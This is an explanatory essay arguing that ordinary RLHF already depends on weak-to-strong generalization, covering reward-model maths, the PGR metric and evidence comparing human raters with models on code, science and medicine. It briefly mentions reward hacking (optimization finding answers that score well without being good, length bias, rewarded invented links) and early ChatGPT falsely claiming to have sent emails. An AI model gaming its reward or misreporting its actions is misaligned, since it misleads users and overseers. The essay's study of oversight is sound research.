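# Ordinary RLHF as Unacknowledged Weak-to-Strong Training

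## How human ratings train a model, and what weak-to-strong generalization means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Human raters compare two or more answers and pick the best one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used it for their own assistants.

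How well a rater can do this job depends on the task. Most adults can tell which of two birthday messages is warmer, but far fewer can tell which of two proofs is sound or which of two thousand-line programs has a bug. On tasks like these, the model may already be more capable than the person judging it. If the model still ends up better than the judgments it learned from, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They mostly study it as a problem for the future, when models will far exceed people. But if raters already know less than the model about some of what they rate, ordinary RLHF may have depended on it all along, without anyone describing it that way.

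### One comparison, step by step

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the basic loop for simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The method was attractive partly because people can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the loop to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Before the comparisons began, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

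For example, a prompt asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. Answer A first checks whether the list is empty. Answer B is shorter and skips the check, so it divides by zero and crashes on an empty list. The rater picks A.

The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for each pair of prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired contests, turns two scores into a prediction:

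P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

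Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The rater picked A, so the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Training shifts the reward model's parameters slightly to reduce that loss, which widens the gap between A and B. At a gap of 1.2, the predicted probability would be 0.77. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction almost three times as strongly, because the reward model had given that choice a low probability. The loss depends only on the rater's choice, whether or not the chosen function works.

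The choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. Answer A handles empty lists, but it is also longer. A reward model could fit this one choice by giving higher scores to careful code or to length, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists length bias among the known problems with the method. Only a large and varied set of comparisons can distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's raters produced such sets efficiently by ranking four to nine answers to a prompt at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

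Raters also make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random. This accounts for lapses of attention but not for a mistake that most raters share, such as preferring B because short code looks cleaner.

The raters' work is now done, at least for the current round. The last stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the word choices in high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a new prompt asks for code that finds the largest number in a list. The language model may handle an empty list in one attempt but not in another. No person compares the two, but if the reward model has learned the right lesson from earlier comparisons, it gives a higher score to the version that handles an empty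 list, and the language model shifts toward writing code like it.

The algorithm does not maximize the raw score. For each answer it counts

s(answer) − β · ln(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the language model now gives to the answer, p_start is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With β at 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), an answer that scores 2 but has become 20 times as likely as it was counts for 2 − 0.1 × ln 20, or 1.7. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters, and hard enough optimization turns up answers that score well without being good. They can also repeat the whole cycle, collecting fresh comparisons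 on the improved model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

Two models learn here, but only the reward model learns directly from the raters. It can be the smaller of the two. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a language model with 175 billion. Because two models learn, "better than the raters" can mean either that the reward model judges answers more accurately than the raters do, or that the language model writes better answers than they could.

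### What the model brings from pretraining

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had gone through further training, answered in two sentences.

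Both models had learned the fact but expressed it differently. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into a useful and safe assistant, and RLHF is now only one part of it. The other parts Lambert describes are fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check such as a unit test or a known answer instead of a rater.

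Pretraining is also why a model may have knowledge its raters lack. A rater has one person's education, while the pretraining text includes pharmacology, case law, chess games and programming forums, much of it written by specialists. To predict such text well, a network has to learn a good deal about these subjects. It also learns the text's errors and guesses, since predicting a confused forum post accurately means producing more confusion. A model may therefore contain the right answer without giving it when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual recall, defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outward behavior.

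On this view, the rater's job is much easier than teaching. A person who could not write a correct proof, or even reliably check one, might still give the network enough of a hint that the developers want *correct* proofs, and the network would already contain most of what it needs to produce them. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory of post-training, but thinks it is likely to hold only for lighter post-training. Developers now use so much computation for reinforcement learning on their leading models that the later stages can create new abilities as well as draw out existing ones. So when a finished assistant outperforms its raters, the extra ability could have come from pretraining, or from automatic checks that did not involve the raters.

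### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made the situation measurable in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned with superhuman models, which people will be able to supervise only weakly. No such models existed to test, so the team, then at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the human. Their setup has three steps, each of which produces a number.

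They train a small model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy is the weak performance. It then labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. Next they train a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those flawed labels. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do on the task with perfect supervision. (In RLHF the weak supervisor would be the rater, and the strong student the reward model or, at one remove, the language model.)

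The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

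Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor gets 60 right. The student could reach 70% by keeping 55 of the supervisor's right answers and correcting 15 of its 40 wrong ones. It would then agree with its supervisor on 80 questions but answer only 70 correctly. This would be a clear case of weak-to-strong generalization, even though the student copied 25 of the supervisor's 40 errors.

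The introduction to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that it is odd for any of this to happen, because the training procedure rewards the student only for matching the labels. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted the labels should end up as a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. They hope for a better result because of pretraining. If the large model already represents the difference between a true and a false answer, then "give the true answer" may be an easier rule for it to learn than "give the answer this particular supervisor would give, errors and all." Which rule it learns depends on how regular the errors are, because a consistent bias is easier to copy than scattered mistakes.

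PGR has limits that matter for judging RLHF. It is a ratio, so a one-point gain can also give 0.5, as when the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79% and the ceiling is 80%. PGR also isn't needed to tell whether the effect occurs. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a mathematical study of linear regression, tests for the effect by checking whether the student's error is lower than the teacher's, and uses PGR to measure its extent. Finally, PGR requires a ceiling, which requires correct labels, so nobody can compute it where it would be most interesting to know, in cases where human judgment is the best available source of labels.

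The baseline can also mislead. Suppose the large model would have scored 72% if simply asked the questions, with no training on the task. If training on weak labels brings it to 70%, the training has made the model worse, but PGR is still 0.5. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring gains from the untrained model's score, using a ratio called the supervision gap recovered.

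That ratio belongs to a related problem, easy-to-hard generalization, which means doing well on hard tasks after training only on easy ones that people can label correctly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that the labels in this problem are reliable but don't cover the hard tasks, while weak-to-strong labels cover the hard tasks but are unreliable.

### The phenomenon and the methods

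People use "weak-to-strong" for both a phenomenon and a research practice, and much of the disagreement about RLHF comes from confusing the two.

Weak-to-strong generalization is just the outcome in which a student does better than the supervisor whose labels trained it. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) define it this way in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, without mentioning how the outcome is produced. Burns and colleagues first look for it under what they call naive fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on the weak labels with nothing added.

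Weak-to-strong methods are techniques that researchers add to improve the student further. Burns and colleagues try several. One adds a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the labels. Another uses a chain of models of increasing size, each of which labels data for the next. A third further trains the student to predict text from the task before it sees any labels.

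Standard RLHF has no confidence term and no chain of models. If a reward model trained that way judges better than its raters, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred, whether or not anyone intended it. A company could therefore depend on weak-to-strong generalization in every model it ships and truthfully report that it has never used a weak-to-strong method. Conversely, a high PGR that researchers reached with a special loss term is little evidence of what plain comparison data achieves in production.

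The distinction between ordinary RLHF and methods designed for weak-to-strong training is not perfectly clear. Developers routinely start a reward model from a language model that has already trained on sample answers, and the extra training on text that Burns and colleagues tested closely resembles this step. A reasonable test is whether developers added the step to overcome errors in the labels or would have taken it anyway.

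## The claim that ordinary RLHF is already weak-to-strong training

The argument that ordinary RLHF is already weak-to-strong training has four steps:

1. On some of the tasks they rate, raters are less competent than the model.
2. The trained model still does those tasks better than its raters could.
3. It does so by generalizing past their labels.
4. So production training already relies on weak-to-strong generalization.

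Different evidence bears on each step. Studies that score raters and models on the same questions test the first step, and comparisons between a finished model and the people who trained it test the second. The third is harder to establish because pretraining or practice against unit tests can also put a model ahead of its raters. The best evidence for it comes from the weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments. The fourth depends on how much of a production pipeline still relies on raters' judgments and how much worse the product would be if the model only copied those judgments.

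The first premise is only about some tasks, so the conclusion is too. Even if the argument works for long computer programs, it may not work for everything else that raters compare.

### Who has come close to saying it

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Several researchers have stated parts of it, usually in passing.

The first premise is fairly common. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, notes that individual annotators have limited skills and don't know every answer available on the internet. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example on the Talk RL podcast in 2022. OpenAI's WebGPT model searched the web and wrote long answers to questions about science, history and current events, and its raters had to judge these answers without necessarily knowing anything about the topics. Schulman also said that language models know "a vastly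 superhuman amount", though they will produce plausible nonsense if prompted badly.

The second premise appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of building an earlier family of chat models. Many on the team at first preferred to train on human-written answers, because a written answer carries more information than a choice between two. They came to think that this limited the model to what the best annotators could write, whereas people can usefully compare answers they could not have written. They suggest that RLHF is what lets models surpass their annotators on certain tasks. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the similar point that people can teach a model to do some simple tasks more accurately than they do themselves.

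Neither of these establishes the third premise. If raters reliably pick the better of two answers, a model can become a better writer than they are by following their labels, without having to go beyond those labels.

Schulman came closer in 2024, when he led OpenAI's post-training team. In the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a company needs raters with expertise in every field, using the video-conversion tool FFmpeg as an example. Schulman replied that it doesn't exactly need them, because the base model was already trained on the FFmpeg manual, and a preference model trained only for helpfulness, with no science or engineering data, will still generalize somewhat to those subjects. He also recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. He said that about 30 training examples fixed this, even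 for abilities the examples didn't mention.

This is the nearest thing to a developer's statement of the argument, but Schulman's example is closer to easy-to-hard generalization than to weak-to-strong, because the raters he described had not labeled the new subject at all. He also told Patel that some of OpenAI's raters were at least as good at the tasks as its researchers, and more careful.

Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 RLHF paper and the weak-to-strong experiments, came closest to the conclusion. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described what he called the "RLHF YOLO story", in which developers collect a lot of human feedback, train on it and hope the model generalizes well to tasks nobody can supervise. But he presented this as an experiment worth running, not as an account of what companies already do. Later in the talk he rejected the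 first premise, saying that "Right now humans are not actually weak supervisors."

### The case that human supervision is still good enough

Leike's reason was that people hired to review responses from ChatGPT or Claude can usually tell whether they are any good. Burns and colleagues took the same view in the original experiments, writing that preference learning assumes high-quality human supervision. When he presented the work shortly before the paper came out, Collin Burns called present supervision "more or less reliable" and showed a short piece of code that doubles a number. A person reading that code can see that it returns 4 when given 2, but nobody could check a million lines of complicated code in the same way.

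Most later accounts also put the problem in the future. BlueDot's introductory explainer, *What is weak to strong generalisation*, says that RLHF works for current systems because evaluators can still tell good behavior from bad. The Decoder, reporting on a weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic ran in 2026, describes it as a model of a future in which humans are the weak teachers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that later that year the company had Claude Sonnet 5 fix alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In this case a weaker supervisor worked on a production-grade model, but the supervisor was another AI, which designed the training instead of just supplying labels, and Anthropic presented the test as preparation for later models.

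In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explained why he expected RLHF to fail eventually. As AI improves, models can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. RLHF should start to fail when models can do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate. If models reach that point on every kind of task at once, it was reasonable to think in 2024 that they had not reached it yet.

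But models and people are good at different things. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike himself says that GPT-4 would beat any human at a trivia quiz but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. If so, each task needs its own pair of lines, and some pairs will have crossed long before others.

Leike's 2024 talk includes a likely example. OpenAI had trained a model to point out bugs in code, a task it chose because people found it hard and models were good at it. Researchers then asked people to tell working programs from broken ones without running them or writing tests. People did better on average with the model's help, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Leike attributed the noisy results to people not being very good at the task. His claim that humans aren't weak supervisors therefore makes most sense as a claim about typical chat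 responses, and it doesn't rule out the first premise for code.

In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, an essay written with help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, Ansh Radhakrishnan says that modern machine learning relies heavily on labelers who are more capable than the model. When they aren't, developers can either strengthen the supervisor, which is called scalable oversight (for example, giving a rater an AI critic), or try to get the model to generalize correctly from flawed labels. The essay presents both as responses to a future problem, but a footnote gives two reasons why training might work even with a weaker labeler. The labeler might label only the cases they are confident about, or the model might find the real structure of the data easier to learn than the labeler's biases. Neither requires a special method, so ordinary RLHF could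 already be benefiting from both.

Sun and colleagues challenge the second premise. They say that current methods rely on human demonstrations or judgments, so human capabilities set an upper limit on what models learn from them. They also say that present-day models operate within the range that people can assess. The idea of a limit is convincing for demonstrations, because a model that imitates its annotators perfectly will write only as well as they do. It is less convincing for judgments. Sun and colleagues base their own method on the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, so a person's judgments should support a higher limit than their writing does. And judgments set a firm limit only if the reward model can't become more accurate than the raters, which would contradict the third premise.

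Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) write in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that it is unclear whether human feedback fundamentally limits the models trained on it. This is a better starting point than assuming that it does, since the answer may differ between tasks and between kinds of error.

### Four meanings of "weaker"

Whether raters are weaker than a model also depends on the task. The most obvious possibility is that they are worse at writing answers, but this can matter little. Leike's essay reports a rough OpenAI finding about the contractors who worked on InstructGPT. A model would need about 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute to match them at judging answers as to match them at writing answers. A model between those two levels would write better answers than its raters and still get useful corrections from them. In this sense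 the first two premises are often true, but they don't support the third, because the labels may still be sound.

Raters can also be worse than the model at judging answers. Leike uses this meaning in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, where weaker supervision is less accurate than the large model, and the experiments measure it too. If raters often choose the worse answer, and the trained model chooses correctly more often than they do, then the model is more accurate than its labels. This is the meaning that makes the argument interesting, and the argument should be judged on it.

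The claim applies only where raters can be wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as particularly useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. When raters choose the warmer of two birthday messages, their preferences come close to being the standard, and a model that disagrees with most of them has probably misjudged what people like. Much ordinary preference data therefore falls outside the claim. A single comparison can also involve both taste and fact. A rater who picks a friendly but false medical answer may be right about the tone but wrong about the medicine.

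A third possibility is that raters know less than the model, but this leads to bad labels only when nothing makes up for the gap. The WebGPT raters knew less, but the model's answers cited web pages, so a rater could check whether a page supported a statement without having studied the subject. Schulman said on Talk RL that the task would have been really hard without those citations, and that with them OpenAI got good feedback in a hard domain.

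This case also suggests that "unacknowledged" is too strong a word for what developers were doing. In the same interview, Schulman said that useful supervision is hard to provide when tasks require a lot of varied technical knowledge, and that he and his colleagues were exploring the use of a second model to write critiques that would help the rater. OpenAI was aware of the gap by 2022, but it tried to close the gap by strengthening the raters rather than knowingly relying on the model to generalize past them.

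Finally, raters may have less time. Someone who would find a bug in an hour can easily miss it in five minutes. In another experiment from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people judged solutions to grade-school math problems. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit the raters to 45 seconds, whereas a WebGPT comparison could take half an hour. A developer can often fix this weakness by paying for more time. A model that does better than hurried raters may be useful to the company that trained it, but we learn little from it about tasks that are too hard for careful experts.

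### Why the label isn't trivial

Every large set of human labels contains mistakes, and models often end up more accurate than the labels they trained on. If that were enough for weak-to-strong generalization, an image classifier trained on photographs with a few wrong labels would qualify, and it would be unsurprising that RLHF does too.

The answer depends on which examples the supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues point out that most research on noisy labels deals with errors that are equally likely on any example. A weak supervisor's errors come from a lack of ability, so they depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct.

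Suppose two groups of raters each compare 1,000 pairs of proofs, and each group chooses correctly 900 times. The flaw is easy to see in 880 of the pairs and subtle in the other 120. The first group is careless and gets 10% of each kind wrong, making 88 mistakes on the easy pairs and 12 on the subtle ones. The second group makes no mistakes on the easy pairs but picks the flawed proof in 100 of the 120 subtle ones, because the flawed proof reads more smoothly.

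Both groups have the same overall accuracy, but only the second gives the model a weak-to-strong problem. The first group's labels are right nine times out of ten on both easy and subtle pairs, so a model can outdo that group by learning the main pattern in the labels. The second group's labels are wrong on five out of every six subtle pairs, so a model trained on them has to contradict those labels to get the subtle pairs right. It might do this if the easy pairs taught it that sound proofs win and it could already recognize a subtle flaw, but it might equally learn that smooth proofs win.

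Somerstep and colleagues draw a similar distinction mathematically, in a simplified regression model. Their weak teacher is either noisy, giving correct answers with random errors added, or biased, giving answers that are consistently off. With a noisy teacher, a student that simply fits the labels will be right on average, though it needs more data than it would with clean labels. With a biased teacher, the student's expected squared error can't be lower than

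(1 / (1 + η))² · T + (η / (1 + η))² · S

plus a further term that is never negative. T is the teacher's squared bias, S is the squared bias of the strong model before this training, and η is how strongly the training pulls the student back toward that earlier model. The KL penalty does a similar job in RLHF.

If η is 0, the lower limit is T, so the student inherits all of the teacher's bias, and more labels from the same teacher won't help. If T, S and η are all 1, the limit falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Under this formula, a student can therefore do better than a biased teacher but can't eliminate the error. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that training directly on weak labels brings little benefit. They instead show the strong model some of the weak labels as examples and have it write new labels before training. Their result comes from a linear model, so we can't use it to estimate the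 size of the effect in a real assistant, but it shows why biased labels are a different problem from noisy ones.

A useful definition of weak-to-strong training for RLHF therefore needs two conditions. The raters' mistakes must come from a lack of ability, so the same people, taking the same care, would tend to repeat them, and the trained model must get those cases right more often than the raters did. The image classifier fails the first condition if its labelers made only occasional slips. Birthday messages fail it too, because raters have little to get wrong. Long programs would meet both conditions if raters kept missing the same kinds of bug and the model trained on their choices learned to avoid those bugs.

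## How the raters' skill compares with the models'

Researchers can test whether raters keep missing the same bugs, and a few have tested this on the people who produce training data. The answer has changed since 2022 because models improved quickly while developers began asking better-qualified people for their judgments.

### Who the first raters were

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues used a test to screen applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting potentially harmful text. They didn't list subject expertise among their aims, and most of the work didn't require it. Almost half the prompts in the comparison data asked for free writing, such as a short story, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. Open questions, where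 an answer can be false, made up 12%. OpenAI also trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Anthropic was less hands-on with its raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it recruited US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and added freelancers from Upwork. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The team chose which of its most prolific workers to keep by reading their conversations with the model, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It didn't filter workers by the quality of their choices, and it largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

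Bai and colleagues told the raters that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. They could have found a dead link with one click, so they had the ability to judge such answers. But if nobody clicks, every rater rewards invented links, and this systematic error teaches the reward model to prefer them.

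### Why agreement is not accuracy

Both companies published agreement rates, which measure how often two people choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63%.

It is tempting to convert these figures into a measure of skill. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability p, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

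agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72.6% gives a p of about 0.84, so InstructGPT's raters would have been wrong on about one comparison in six.

But these assumptions often fail. If two people disagree about which birthday message is warmer, neither has made a mistake, and the formula underestimates their competence. Shared mistakes make it overestimate their competence. In the earlier proofs example, one group of raters chose the flawed proof in 100 of 1,000 pairs because it read more smoothly. If every rater made the same 100 mistakes, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong 10% of the time. People do make mistakes like this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked four people about an event that never happened, and three of them named a real treaty.

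Agreement also depends on how a company words the task. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. They agreed more on the separate questions even though splitting the task didn't make them more knowledgeable. OpenAI's second group of InstructGPT raters never took the screening test, but they agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the group that had passed it.

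Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a set of comparisons with an answer key, which Anthropic had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model chose correctly 86% of the time, while people who took the test for another company's project averaged 75%. Those people weren't the crowdworkers who had trained the reward model, so this is only weak evidence that the model had become a better judge than its own raters.

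### Questions outside a rater's field

GPQA, a science test from 2023, shows how much depends on whom a company hires. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions that they meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% |
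| Skilled people from other fields, with over 30 minutes on average and web access | 34% |
| GPT-4, when the test came out | 39% |
| Specialists in the field | 65% |

The specialists' score rises to 74% without the questions they later identified as flawed. In 2023, capable non-specialists with half an hour and web access already did slightly worse than GPT-4 on these questions, while specialists did far better.

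A rater's job is easier in one respect than that of the people who took GPQA, because a rater can check the reasoning in two written answers, while the test takers had only four options to choose from. GPQA therefore probably overstates how often an outsider would prefer the wrong answer.

Leading models have since improved a great deal, but the human scores don't apply to GPQA Diamond, the version of the test that developers now use most. Its 198 questions were chosen because both expert checkers answered them correctly and most outsiders got them wrong, so comparing a model's Diamond score with the experts' 65% makes the model look better than it should.

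### Bugs in ordinary code

The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which compared CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to critique code, with the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. To create an answer key, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one.

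Other contractors, from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Although they could run the code and look things up in manuals, they caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than an ordinary version of ChatGPT prompted for a critique. The models did better even though OpenAI had told the people inserting bugs to choose ones that a model critic sometimes missed.

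McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did poorly. The most important is that they wrote shorter reviews. They also sometimes lacked knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. Only the last two reasons are clearly limits of ability. The result is therefore strong evidence that production raters missed bugs that models caught, but weaker evidence that the raters couldn't have found those bugs.

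The contractors did, however, make far fewer trivial complaints than the models and report far fewer bugs that weren't there. A judge who finds every real bug but also marks working code as broken will still produce bad labels. The programs in the test were also short, and the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the errors raters had already found in ChatGPT's code.

A second test used real training data. The team ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers that ChatGPT's raters had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged the problem serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

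This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out, and a mistaken critique can persuade a rater to mark down a good answer. But the team found hundreds of errors this way, so OpenAI's raters were certainly approving some faulty answers.

McAleese and colleagues conclude that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, said in a talk the same year that humans are not yet weak supervisors. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless he meant only typical chat answers.

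### Specialists and rubrics

If general raters know too little, a company can hire specialists, but this helps only while the specialists can still see what is wrong with the model's answers. OpenAI compared doctors with its models on HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors wrote some answers on their own and others by editing a model's answer. With models from September 2024, the edited answers scored higher than the models' originals, and the doctors' unaided answers scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the doctors.

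The editing result is better evidence of rating skill than the unaided answers are, because a doctor has to notice what is wrong with an answer to improve it. Doctors could evidently still improve the models' answers in September 2024. The April 2025 scores suggest that they had little left to correct by the benchmark's standards. But the benchmark rewards completeness, so a doctor who writes a short, sensible reply may lose points for omissions that wouldn't matter to a patient. OpenAI designed the benchmark and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. It checked these scores against doctors' own and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. If agreement is a fair measure, the model judges medical answers about as well as a doctor does.

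General crowdworkers compared less well with a model that year. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support their users' agency, had 468 people rate 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score more closely than individual raters agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that advantage may only mean that o3 was more consistent. But when the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the raters, they tended to agree with o3. They suspected that the raters knew too little about the subject or had spent too little time on it.

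HealthBench also illustrates a change in what experts do. It scores answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, and the whole benchmark has about 48,000 of these criteria. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance. An expert can write that down once, and a model can check any number of answers against it. This helps when an expert could list the essentials in advance but would overlook an omission in a long, fluent answer. It doesn't help with errors that the expert never thought to list.

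OpenAI went from screening raters for sensitivity in 2022 to consulting experienced programmers and doctors by 2025. But the HealthBench and CriticGPT comparisons are tests, so they don't show how much of a finished model's training data comes from specialists.

### Where people still do better

Some kinds of expert judgment have been harder for models to match. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

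Scores from other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person, pointed to the same choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

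Nobody carried out the projects to see which was better, so the 77% doesn't measure accuracy in the usual sense. With about 90 pairs, both percentages have a margin of error of about ten points. Before any discussion, and with their less confident judgments included, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A company that asked a single expert to judge each pair might therefore get labels that are barely better than chance.

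*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields chose to work on. The proposals matched the researchers' choices poorly, mainly because the agents turned promising directions into different concrete approaches than the researchers did. This is weaker evidence than TASTE's, since an unusual approach isn't necessarily a bad one.

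Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

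These results measure how well models do the work, not how well they judge it, so they bear on RLHF only indirectly. They suggest that Epoch's staff could still find fault with the models' output. But the staff knew what each piece of work was for, and a contractor comparing two project plans for an unfamiliar organization might miss the same faults.

People may not have a clear advantage over the best models even on tasks that need no expertise. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, collected 544 such prompts, including one that asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the set from questions that some model had failed and at least three out of four people had answered correctly. The top five models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to answer four versions of a question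 correctly, four times each.

This shows that models are unreliable on easy tasks, but not that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8% of the final questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed the questions that people found hardest. Nobody tested the same people on several versions of a question. If mistakes were independent across versions, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all four versions right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴), even with only one attempt at each.

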